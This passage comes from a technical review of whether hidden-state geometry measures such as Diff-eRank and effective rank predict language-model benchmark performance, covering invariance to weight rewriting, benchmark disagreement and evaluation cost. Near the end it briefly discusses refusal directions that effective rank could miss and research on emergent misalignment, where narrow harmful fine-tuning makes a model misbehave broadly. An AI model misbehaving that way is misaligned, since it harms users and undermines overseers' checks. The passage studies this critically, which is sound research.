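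Diff-eRank scales each hidden state to length 1, but that makes no difference here because the four states have equal lengths before and after the change. Diff-eRank would rise by 0.94, because the untrained baseline doesn't change. Matrix Nuclear-Norm would fall from 0.71 to 0.55. Both changes would count as improvements, although the model makes exactly the same predictions. The cosine distance between the first two states would drop from 1 to 0.02.

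*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves a related result about recovering a model's final hidden state from its output probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their scores, which is a linear function of the hidden state. Someone who sees all the probabilities can therefore recover that state, but only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. This matrix is the A in the example, and it can change the spectrum, so a model's outputs alone don't determine its effective rank.

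### Where a transformer allows this

Real models offer a simple way to make this change. Before the unembedding, many of them apply RMSNorm, which divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by its own learned number, called the gain. With x for the hidden state after the division and γ for the list of gains, the scores are

W(γ ⊙ x) = (W diag(γ))x,

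where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and diag(γ) is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal. A developer can therefore multiply the gains into the unembedding matrix and set them all to 1. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use this step to line up separately trained models before merging them. They show that it also works for LayerNorm, an older design that subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias. If a model ties its unembedding matrix to its input vectors, the rewritten file has to store the two separately.

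A developer who does this changes the hidden states taken after the gain, and Wei and colleagues use the hidden states just before the prediction step. The effect on a given model depends on how unequal its gains are.

Other rewritings don't change effective rank. Li and Shen show that in an RMSNorm model without gains, one can rotate the hidden states at every layer, or multiply them all by the same number, and adjust the weights to compensate. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) covers the special case of reordering the entries and flipping their signs, which works even when the model's two matrices are tied. None of these changes affects the eigenvalues' shares of the variance, which determine effective rank. Matrix Nuclear-Norm can change under rotation because it adds up column lengths. If two tokens are at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0), it equals 0.5,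 but after a rotation by 45 degrees it equals 0.71.

| Change, with weights adjusted to compensate | Loss and accuracy | Effective rank | Cosine distance | Matrix Nuclear-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering entries or flipping signs | same | same | same | same |
| Multiplying all entries by one number | same | same | same | same |
| Rotation | same | same | same | can change |
| Multiplying entries by different numbers | same | can change | can change | can change |

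Rotations and gains together can produce any spectrum with the same number of nonzero eigenvalues. A developer could rotate the hidden states until each axis lines up with one eigenvector, then choose the gains to set the variance along each axis. A researcher can prevent this by measuring the hidden states after the division but before the gain, where the rewritings that Li and Shen describe can only rotate them.

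Statistics of the unembedding matrix W, including its effective rank and the dispersion gap, have the same problem, since W changes whenever the gains are multiplied into it.

### Does this matter in practice?

Training doesn't set the matrix A at random, so models with the same design and training recipe may end up with similar patterns of gains. Effective rank could still track ability among those models. The algebra shows only that a model's behaviour doesn't determine the value. This limitation matters more when the models come from different developers or when somebody has modified the files.

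*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives an example of the harm this kind of dependence can do. Gradients measure how strongly the loss responds to small changes in each weight. Some developers use them to rank attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, and decide which to remove from a model. Each head multiplies two sets of numbers called queries and keys, so doubling the queries and halving the keys leaves the output the same, but it changes the gradients and therefore the ranking.

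Two versions of a film-review classifier made identical predictions, but 4 of the 22 heads chosen for removal differed between them. After the removal, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing. Kim chose the rescaling in that case, but notes that common compression tools also make changes that preserve a model's outputs. Some move scale from the hidden states into the weights, and others rotate the hidden states before deleting part of them. A compressed copy of an open model can therefore have different internal coordinates from the original.

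Kim proposes an audit that would also suit intrinsic measures. The researcher rewrites each model, confirms that its outputs are unchanged, recomputes the measure, and checks whether the models still rank in the same order. Wei and colleagues don't report such a check for Diff-eRank.

Another solution is to measure the spread of the scores Wh instead of the hidden states. The scores' covariance matrix is WCWᵀ, and the A in the new W cancels the A in the new C. But this measures the model's outputs, so we would have to show that it provides information that loss doesn't.

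### A few entries can dominate

Even without any rewriting, most of the value can come from a small part of the hidden state. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each entry of the hidden state contributed to the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens, using versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet with 768 entries per hidden state. In two late layers of XLNet, a single entry supplied about 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, one entry had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

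They then set individual entries to zero and compared the models' predictions before and after. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the entries that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. So for at least some models, cosine distance mostly reflects entries that have little influence on predictions. Many of these entries responded mainly to full stops or to a token's position in the text.

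A large constant entry lowers representation dispersion because it makes all the hidden states point in nearly the same direction. Effective rank avoids this by subtracting the mean, but an entry that varies a lot can still affect it. After subtracting the mean, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three entries still dominated the variation in similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

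Their preferred remedy was standardisation, which also divides each entry by its standard deviation. This brought the models' word similarities closer to human ratings in nearly all layers. Standardisation would also cancel the effect of the gains, but it makes effective rank depend on rotation. For example, if two uncorrelated entries have variances of 2 and 0.5, standardisation makes both variances 1, and the effective rank is 2. If we rotate the hidden states by 45 degrees first, the entries have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6. Standardisation doesn't remove that correlation, so the effective rank is 1.65.

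### One token can dominate too

Many language models also give one token, usually the first, a hidden state far longer than the rest, and its largest entries are called massive activations. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved that massive activations lower matrix entropy. If M is the squared length of the first token's hidden state and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the largest direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length.

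Suppose a passage has 100 tokens with perpendicular hidden states, the first of length 100 and the other 99 of length 1. The first token's direction then accounts for 99% of the total squared length, and the effective rank is about 1.1. Leaving that token out of the calculation raises the effective rank to 99, even though the model hasn't changed.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Matrix entropy dropped at the layers where the length of the first token's hidden state jumped, and the two changes had an average correlation of −0.9. To test the cause, they removed the feed-forward step's contribution to the first token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the jump to one layer, and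 finds that the first token's hidden state becomes almost the same whatever the input. Low entropy in the middle layers may therefore be very weak evidence of how the model organises the text.

The calculation in Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' proof doesn't subtract the mean or scale the hidden states to equal length. Diff-eRank does both, but a very long first token can still lower the effective rank. In the example above, the first token pulls the mean towards itself, so subtracting the mean gives the other 99 tokens a shared component, and the effective rank is about 19 instead of 98. The effect disappears if the first token is only 10 times as long as the others.

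Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that token lengths become much more equal near the end of the network, with the ratio falling from more than 1,000 to less than 10. This is a reason to prefer the last layer. In OPT, whether Diff-eRank rose or fell with model size also depended on the layer used.

### Length, tokenizer and sample size

Changing the text can affect the value more than changing the model does. In the OPT tests, even the largest model had a far lower Diff-eRank on OpenBookQA's short questions than the smallest model had on ordinary passages.

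Small changes to the input text can also change how models rank. Li, Xia and colleagues computed Matrix Nuclear-Norm for Cerebras-GPT models on question-and-answer pairs, with and without an added prompt. Without a prompt, the 2.7B model had a slightly lower, and so better, value than the 1.3B model (0.1501 against 0.1510). With each of the three prompts they tried, the 1.3B model had the better value. They also found that reversing or shuffling sentences raised Matrix Nuclear-Norm.

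Giving every model the same text doesn't fully solve this, because different tokenizers split it into different numbers of tokens. Suppose the true participation ratio is 400 for model A's hidden states and 200 for model B's. A's tokenizer splits a passage into 50 tokens, and B's into 60. The approximation from Chun and colleagues gives about 44 for A and 46 for B, which reverses their order. With 10,000 vectors from each model, the estimates would be about 385 and 196.

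Researchers can equalise the numbers by taking one vector per passage, such as the hidden state of its last token. The number of passages should be well above the width of the widest model, as Arputharaj and colleagues assume in their comparison of vision models. Diff-eRank, by contrast, uses a separate covariance matrix for each text, and a typical paragraph has far fewer tokens than the 5,120 entries in OPT-13B's hidden states.

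### Should a study divide by width?

Wider hidden states have room for more directions, and greater width may also raise the untrained baseline in Diff-eRank. Dividing effective rank by width can overcorrect for this. If the variance along the j-th largest direction is proportional to 1/j, the effective rank is about 180 for a width of 1,000 and 425 for a width of 4,000. Dividing by width gives 0.18 and 0.11, so the narrower model now has the higher value, although both spectra follow the same rule.

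Arputharaj and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated spectra. Across their 260 vision models, dividing RankMe by width changed its correlation with accuracy from 0.42 to −0.55 on satellite images and from 0.46 to 0.01 on scene recognition.

### Different models agree about texts

In *From Internal Representations to Text Quality*, Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) used the same kinds of statistics to compare texts instead of models. They had eight language models rewrite 3,000 film reviews, 1,000 in each of three languages. Six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, including three of the eight, then read the originals and the rewrites. For each reader, the researchers computed effective rank, intrinsic dimension and several other statistics, averaged over the layers.

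The nine sources of text ranked in much the same order whichever model processed the text. The lowest rank correlation between any two models was 0.947, even though one was a diffusion model, which doesn't generate text one token at a time. Yusupov and colleagues conclude that the statistics depend more on the text than on the model processing it.

The 0.947 figure probably overstates the agreement on any single statistic. With nine sources and no ties, a single rank correlation can be 0.933 or 0.950 but nothing in between, so 0.947 must come from pooling or averaging several statistics. If statistics with very different scales were pooled, the readers would agree partly because one statistic is always larger than another. Length could also explain the agreement, since a longer rewrite would tend to have a higher effective rank for every reader, and the prompt asked the models to keep only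 roughly to the original length.

The result still fits the other evidence that much of the signal comes from the text, but it doesn't show that the measures are useless for comparing models. If three texts have values of 30, 40 and 50 in one model and 35, 45 and 55 in another, the values correlate perfectly, but the models still differ by 5 on every text. When each model processes a different text, as in Li, Xia and colleagues' ranking of chat models, a difference between the texts can be mistaken for a difference between the models.

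Yusupov and colleagues found a higher effective rank in rewrites by one model, Starling, than in the human originals, even though they treat a high value as a sign of natural, human-like writing. The differences between human and generated text were also smaller in German and Russian than in English.

### What to decide before looking at benchmark scores

A study that tests whether an intrinsic measure predicts benchmark scores should settle these choices first:

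- **Coordinates:** whether to take the hidden states before or after the gain.
- **Layer:** which one to use, and how to find the matching layer in a deeper or shallower model.
- **Tokens:** whether to include the first token, and whether to use every token or one per passage.
- **Scaling:** whether to subtract the mean, set each vector to length 1 or standardise each entry.
- **Text:** which passages every model will read, and how long they will be.
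- **Sample size:** how many vectors to use per model, and whether to correct the estimate for small samples.
- **Formula:** which statistic to compute, whether to divide it by width, and how to average over texts.
- **Direction:** whether a higher or a lower value should mean a better model.

Even two options for each of the eight choices would give 256 versions of the measure. If none of them were related to accuracy, about 13 would still pass the usual 1-in-20 test for statistical significance on average, and a researcher who picked a version after seeing the results could report one of those.

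## When would a good internal score go with poor task performance?

If two benchmarks rank the same models differently, no single score can match both rankings, because it must differ from one of them on every pair of models that the benchmarks put in opposite orders. Kendall's τ, the measure of pairwise agreement used in the LiDAR tests, gives the exact limit. Two benchmarks with a τ of 0.52 order 24% of pairs differently. Any single ranking must then differ from the two benchmarks on an average of at least 12% of pairs, so its average τ with them can't exceed 0.76. In general, the limit is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is the agreement between the two benchmarks. This limit applies to intrinsic measures, loss and parameter counts.

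### How far benchmarks disagree

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 open models from six families on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The average τ over all 276 pairs of benchmarks was 0.52, so no single ranking could have an average τ above 0.76 with the 24 benchmarks. Some pairs had a much lower τ, such as −0.04 for NQ-Open, which tests factual knowledge, and QQP, which tests whether a model can recognize questions that mean the same thing. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately, with a τ of 0.55.

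They attribute much of the conflict to unequal preparation. A weaker model can beat a stronger one if its training data contained more examples of the task. Their remedy, train-before-test, gives every model the same practice. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned each model on the benchmark's training examples at three learning rates, kept the version that did best on validation questions, and tested it on separate questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average τ between benchmarks rose to 0.76, rising for 274 of the 276 pairs, and the limit for a single ranking rose to 0.88.

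Much of this agreement comes from differences in size. When they grouped models by number of parameters, the benchmarks agreed less:

| Model size | Average τ before fine-tuning | Average τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1B to 2B | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2B to 3B | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6B to 7B | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7B to 8B | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9B to 10B | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

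Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the limit is about 0.60 before fine-tuning, so even an ideal measure would misrank at least a fifth of model pairs on an average benchmark. Some of the disagreement among models of the same size must be noise, because their scores are closer together. Across all 61 models, though, noise explains little of the disagreement, since counting statistically indistinguishable scores as ties raised the average only from 0.52 to 0.58.

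### Could the measures track potential?

Defenders of intrinsic measures can use these results to answer their critics. A benchmark score reflects both a model's ability and its preparation for the test. A statistic of hidden states on ordinary text might be less sensitive to preparation, and so might track a model's performance after fine-tuning, which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call its potential. Potential would also be easier to capture in a single number, since one combined score accounts for 86% of the variance in the table of models and benchmarks after fine-tuning, compared with 70% before.

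Nobody seems to have tested this for effective rank, Diff-eRank or representation dispersion. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested loss, but no hidden-state statistics, using text written in 2025, after the models' release. For base models, the ranking by loss before fine-tuning correlated with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. An intrinsic measure would have to beat that figure on the same models.

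Loss is easier to beat as a predictor of task performance when all the models are the same size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, changing the training objective or the mixture of text, then fine-tuned each on three kinds of task. Ordinary perplexity identified the better variant in only 33% to 38% of the 1,225 pairs, which is worse than chance. This is probably because some variants were trained to fill gaps in a text instead of only predicting the next token. Perplexity on a gap-filling task identified the better variant in 61% to 70% of pairs.

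*Next Token Perception Score* (2025) cites another finding that, among models with identical pre-training loss, the ones that did best on later tasks were in flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. An internal measure could therefore help predict task performance when the loss can't separate the models. But flatness is a different property from effective rank, and a model can be in a flat minimum without having a high effective rank, or vice versa.

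The closest test of geometry is Kulkarni and colleagues' study of 108 small models, in which effective rank didn't reliably predict loss after fine-tuning. They also checked how much the models forgot after fine-tuning on Python code. The models' losses on the original kind of text were very similar, largely regardless of the unembedding matrix's effective rank before fine-tuning. These results are only weak evidence against the idea that effective rank measures potential, because the models were tiny and the study measured loss instead of benchmark accuracy.

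Some methods forecast the results of fine-tuning from a model's internals, but they also use information about the task. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks hidden states into interpretable features, identifies which ones fine-tuning is likely to shift, and relates those features to a chosen subject area. The resulting score correlated above 0.7 with the actual changes in performance. *LENSLLM* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead models how a language model behaves during fine-tuning. Neither method gives one general number per model, so the conflict between benchmarks limits them less.

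### The same shape can serve different uses

We can't tell from effective rank whether a model uses its hidden states well, as with the shuffled image vectors described earlier. Suppose the hidden states are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the right next token is "yes" when the second entry is positive and "no" when it's negative. A model whose unembedding matrix chooses between the tokens by the second entry is always right, while one that uses the first entry is right half the time. Both models have an effective rank of 1.65 and the same participation ratio and dispersion.

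Training would quickly correct such a crude mismatch. A more realistic concern is that trained models differ in how well their hidden states line up with the unembedding matrix. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) introduced a measure of this called Subspace PGA. It tests how closely the distances between hidden states at a given layer align with the readout subspace, a set of directions through which the unembedding matrix reads the hidden state. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which this alignment exceeds the average for random subspaces of the same size.

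Xu tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. Alignment in their intermediate layers was far stronger than chance, with peak z-scores between 9 and 24. During training, Pythia models with hidden states of up to 1,024 entries (the 70M, 160M and 410M models) gradually lost the alignment in their late layers, while those with at least 2,048 entries kept it. In the small models, a few dominant directions had moved away from the readout subspace, and removing them restored the alignment.

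Xu reports that neither spectral measures nor loss curves showed this difference, which supports the claim that a representation's shape alone does not fully show how it is used. But the small models' loss kept improving while their alignment fell. A tester who treated higher alignment as better would therefore have preferred worse checkpoints. Subspace PGA can describe how a model is organised, but this result is a reason not to rank models by it.

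In November 2026, Xu rewrote the paper as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. The new main text reports a different experiment and no longer includes Subspace PGA. Xu took the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least and replaced each text's component along them with an average value. In all ten models tested, this changed the token scores less than random changes of equal length did, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

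A model can have a good internal score but perform poorly on a task because distance counts every token equally, while a prediction depends mostly on a few plausible ones. Suppose a model is split evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one token's score by 0.1 and lowering the other's by the same amount shifts the probabilities to about 55% and 45%. The same change to two tokens that each have a probability of one in a million has almost no effect on the prediction, although the distance is the same.

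The effect varied a lot between texts. Depending on the model, the change along the weakly amplified directions had a larger effect than random changes in 47% to 68% of texts, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu argues that comparing representations by distance can miss differences that matter for prediction, but didn't test this on the comparison methods themselves. In principle, effective rank and cosine distance have the same weakness, since neither accounts for which differences between hidden states affect plausible tokens.

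The lengths of hidden states can also make an internal score misleading. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found that in late layers, the angles between hidden states reflect how similar the predictions are, while the lengths carry contextual information that doesn't determine the prediction. This is a reason to prefer measures that scale hidden states to equal length, as Diff-eRank does, over those that use the raw covariance.

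*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) ranks directions by how much a small movement along each one changes the output. Its effective dimension counts the directions with a large enough effect. Unlike ordinary effective rank, this count could differ between the two toy models above if their unembedding matrices used different numbers of directions. Here each uses one, so even this count might not separate them. It also doesn't measure whether a large effect favours the right token or the wrong one.

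### Where an internal score could mislead

Researchers have demonstrated some of the situations in which internal scores and task performance could come apart. For others, there is only an argument.

**Specialised training** led to a wrong ranking in one case, when the cosine version of the dispersion gap put Llama 2-7B above CodeLlama-7B for coding. For hidden-state measures, the problem is supported mostly by reasoning rather than by observed wrong rankings. Extra training on code or mathematics may improve those skills without changing how the model represents the Wikipedia passages used for the measurement.

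Using text from the relevant field might help, but the result would depend on the field. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compared models that differ ninefold in size. On legal reasoning, the larger model's hidden states were organised very differently from the smaller model's. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance barely changed, from 237 to 235. If the larger model was better at those questions, as larger models usually are, this statistic would not have reflected the improvement.

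Instruction tuning weakens the link between loss and potential. The average τ was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt explain that instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making predictions of general text worse. Different stages of post-training also push effective rank in opposite directions, so a model's latest stage could plausibly affect its place in a ranking, though nobody seems to have tested this on a large set of instruction-tuned models.

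*The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) reports that alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves towards users, changed the matrices that write into the hidden state in ways that were close to random relative to the main directions of the unembedding matrix. A measure based on those directions may therefore capture little of what alignment training does, though the finding doesn't establish this.

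Many models answer more accurately when they can first write out thousands of tokens of reasoning. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems with a limit of 500 tokens and 70% with a limit of 8,000. Its hidden states on a fixed Wikipedia passage are the same in both cases, so its effective rank there is too. Two models could have the same effective rank on the passage but gain very different amounts from longer reasoning.

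A tester could measure a model's hidden states while it works on a problem. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites a study in which a simple linear classifier predicted rewards from those states nearly as well as a full model trained to score answers. The states therefore contain information about whether an answer is correct. But the classifier has to be trained on scored answers, so the study doesn't show that a label-free statistic such as effective rank can capture the same information.

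Access to a search engine or calculator can raise a model's task score without changing its weights or its hidden states on ordinary text, so an intrinsic measure computed from these would stay the same. Such a measure might still reflect how well a model can learn to use tools, but researchers don't seem to have compared any intrinsic measure with scores on tool-use tasks.

A model might also have a good internal score but lack **particular facts**, though this has mostly been argued rather than demonstrated. Learning a company's new address might take only a small change to a model, which would barely affect a statistic averaged over thousands of unrelated tokens. Benchmark results don't settle whether this happens. NQ-Open had an average τ of only 0.23 with the other benchmarks, the lowest of the 24. That rose to 0.44 when every benchmark's prompts included five worked examples and 0.74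 after fine-tuning, so much of the conflict came from preparation for the tasks rather than missing facts.

**Refusal and other safety behaviour** may depend on so few directions that losing them barely changes effective rank. If a model uses 1,000 directions equally and loses the one that makes it refuse harmful requests, its effective rank falls only from 1,000 to 999. If the direction remains but its effect on the output is reversed, effective rank doesn't change at all.

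*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives some evidence that a limited set of directions can control such behaviour. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave much more widely, and the paper links it to a subspace in one model. However, its results don't show whether removing the subspace took away the misbehaviour specifically or the model's ability to play any character. The paper also didn't test whether effective rank would miss the change.

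### Leaked test questions

As with loss, measuring on unrelated text keeps a model from improving its value just by recalling leaked test answers.

Detecting that a benchmark score is inflated is much harder. A model might have a high score and a poor internal value because it was trained on the answers, because it was legitimately trained in the subject, or because the measure is inaccurate. The correlations that Chakraborty and colleagues found between hidden-state measures and benchmarks are too weak to distinguish these explanations. With a correlation of −0.7, the measure accounts for 49% of the variance in scores. If benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of about 11, so a leak that added 5 points would be indistinguishable from ordinary error.

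A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, only one of them on leaked test questions, and check whether the measure identifies the inflated score. The closest result is that StALT fell when Qwen3-4B was trained on solutions to the test problems, but legitimate training in mathematics might have the same effect. There is no equivalent evidence for Diff-eRank or dispersion.

Train-before-test addresses a related problem by giving all models some practice at the task, but it can't make a model forget test answers it has memorised. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also note that the training sets are public, so some models may have seen them already and gain less from the practice.

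### If developers trained towards the measure

Chakraborty and colleagues criticise benchmarks by citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a score becomes less informative once developers optimise for it. The same would apply to an intrinsic measure used to rank models publicly. Cheating on a benchmark usually requires additional training, whereas a developer can change effective rank by rescaling a few weights, without altering any prediction.

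Even developers who didn't rewrite the weights could choose training settings, such as larger batches or stronger weight decay, to improve the score. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that very large batches can leave the unembedding matrix with a high rank but little useful structure, somewhat like that of a model with random weights. They recommend tuning these settings for performance rather than geometry.

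Some researchers already include geometry in the training objective, and this can help. For example, rewarding dispersion slightly improved perplexity in short training runs. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) penalised overlap between parallel parts of a model's computation. A stronger penalty improved results on most tests of hallucination, which is when a model presents false information as true, but made perplexity worse. A ranking based on low overlap would have placed the model with the stronger penalty higher, even for users who did not want that trade-off.

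The training in *Right Makes Might* makes the hidden states of correct attempts at a problem more similar, and so less dispersed, at a chosen position. This similarity could accompany better reasoning, even though greater dispersion across unrelated texts accompanies better prediction. Developers who set a single dispersion target for all cases could therefore undo a useful change.

Combining measures makes it harder to score well by accident. *The Devil is in the Spectrum* (2026), which changes training to prevent hidden states from collapsing, uses both average cosine similarity and stable rank. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values of the hidden states divided by the largest squared singular value. Low similarity counts as good only if stable rank is high. This excludes hidden states that point in just two opposite directions, which can have low average similarity but have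 a stable rank of 1.

Developers could still manipulate a combined score. Testers could catch a simple rewriting of the weights by checking whether predictions changed along with the measure. A training recipe chosen for its effect on geometry would be harder to catch, because it would change the predictions too.

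## Are the measures cheaper or more accurate than other shortcuts?

Intrinsic measures cost far less than the most expensive benchmarks, but so do several other shortcuts. A tester can compute a model's loss, run the model on a few hundred benchmark questions, or estimate its scores from its training compute or from scores that other people have published. An intrinsic measure is worth using only if it costs less than these shortcuts or predicts more accurately for the same money.

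### What the measures cost

Wei and colleagues report that computing Diff-eRank on dolly-15k for a model with 1.3 billion parameters takes about an hour on one A800 processor. Li, Xia and colleagues timed matrix entropy and Matrix Nuclear-Norm on Cerebras-GPT models:

| Model | Matrix entropy (seconds) | Matrix Nuclear-Norm (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 624 | 73 | 8.6 |
| 1.3B | 6,760 | 379 | 17.8 |
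| 6.7B | 38,791 | 1,598 | 24.3 |
| 13B | 59,028 | 2,984 | 19.8 |

Running the model should take only a small part of the hour. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a 1.3B model needs about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations if the texts contain 3 million tokens. A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, about a third of the A800's peak, would finish in about 80 seconds. Running the untrained copy as well doubles this to under three minutes. Finding eigenvalues and running code that doesn't keep the processor busy probably take up the rest of the hour.

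Much of the eigenvalue work is also avoidable. Each hidden state of Cerebras-GPT-13B has 5,120 entries, so the covariance matrix is 5,120 × 5,120, and the work of finding its eigenvalues grows with the cube of its width. But for a 200-token text, at most 199 of those eigenvalues are nonzero. A tester can get them from a 200 × 200 matrix of dot products between the tokens' centred and scaled hidden states, with hundreds of times less arithmetic. This would probably remove most of Matrix Nuclear-Norm's speed advantage, which is the main reason to accept a measure that ignores correlations between columns.

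A multiple-choice benchmark of similar size does not take much more computing time. In one common format, the model reads a question with lettered answers, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters. That takes one pass through the model per question, while Diff-eRank takes two per text, one with the trained model and one with the untrained copy. In another format, the tester appends each answer to the question separately, which takes four passes for four answers. OpenBookQA's 500 questions then need 2,000 passes of about 14 tokens each. At the speed assumed above, a 13B model would finish in about eight seconds. Diff-eRank needs half as many passes on the same questions and would finish about four seconds sooner, which is too small a difference to affect the choice of a model.

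### Where benchmarks are expensive

Costs rise when models have to write long answers, and rise much further for agents, which work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected the June 2026 cost of testing three leading models on software and assistant tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a figure for PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate 20 research papers. The first three rows below use that article's price of $2.50 per hour for an H100, a faster processor than the A800:

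| Evaluation | Cost of one run |
|---|---|
| Diff-eRank, 1.3B model | $2.50 |
| Matrix Nuclear-Norm, 13B model | $2 |
| Matrix entropy, 13B model | $41 |
| GAIA (165 assistant tasks) | $122 to $1,305 |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software tasks) | $715 to $935 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (517 software tasks) | $641 to $2,270 |
| PaperBench (20 papers) | about $9,500 |

Repeating runs to measure reliability multiplies these costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000 with one run of each evaluation, and the same article estimates that eight runs of each would cost $320,000.

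These figures overstate what intrinsic measures could save, because the expensive runs mostly use closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't read. Open models can be much cheaper to test. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives costs for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified that range from $0.08 per task for DeepSeek R1, an open model, to $32 per task for Claude Opus 4.1, or from $4 to $1,600 for all 50 tasks. Some agent benchmarks are generally cheap, and the cheapest in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) averages $13 per evaluation.

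A cheaper measure is also useful only if it predicts the scores it would replace, and nobody seems to have tested intrinsic measures against agent scores. Agent scores depend partly on the scaffold, the software that manages the agent's tools and memory, and a model's hidden states on ordinary text can't reflect the scaffold's effect.

Agent tasks now carry much of the weight in model comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives them at least 40% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for ranking models. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, so users can't simply run the whole index on a model they have fine-tuned. A cheap substitute for agent tasks would be valuable, but intrinsic measures have the least evidence behind them on these tasks.

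The case for saving compute is stronger for developers who test many checkpoints. Pythia's developers released 2,464 checkpoints, and evaluating that many on a large set of benchmarks can take more compute than training the models. Measuring hidden states on 1,000 texts per checkpoint would take far less, and measuring loss on the same texts would take even less than that.

### Loss on new text

In a 13B model with 5,120 entries per hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,000, the unembedding matrix has about 256 million weights, or 2% of the total. Computing loss from the final hidden states therefore adds about 2% to the compute. Diff-eRank needs a second full pass, so it takes more compute than loss does.

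Comparing loss between families takes some care with tokenizers. The conversion from loss per token to bits per character is

bits per character = loss × tokens / (characters × ln 2).

Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and its tokens average four characters, while model B has a loss of 2.3 and its tokens average five. A has the lower loss per token, but B needs fewer bits per character (0.66, against 0.72 for A). The comparison should also give both models the same amount of preceding text. A limit of 2,048 tokens would give B about 10,000 characters of context and A about 8,000, which would favour B.

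Since *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* in 2024, tests have mostly supported using loss to rank base models from different developers. In the train-before-test study, loss ranked about 89% of base-model pairs in the same order as benchmarks did after fine-tuning, compared with about 75% of instruction-tuned pairs. Loss is still a poor guide for comparing models trained with different objectives.

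### A few hundred questions

Another shortcut is to run only part of a benchmark. If a tester draws the questions at random and the model's accuracy is 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 points, with 100 questions and 1.6 points with 1,000. The average error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so a score from 100 random questions is off by about 4 points on average.

The error is smaller when the sample covers much of the benchmark. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), random samples of 20% of the questions missed the full score by an average of 2.4 points on TruthfulQA, 3.0 on IFEval and 1.0 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The better version of SparseEval, a method that learns how to weight a chosen subset, missed by 9.7 points on TruthfulQA, also using 20% of the questions, and the error hardly fell when it used half the benchmark.

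Other methods do beat random sampling. Many of them use item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In a simple version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1/(1 + exp(−αθ + β)),

where θ is the model's ability, α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and β is its difficulty. With α = 2 and β = 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance. Researchers estimate α and β from the answers of earlier models. They then run a new model on a few questions, estimate its ability, and use the formula to fill in the rest.

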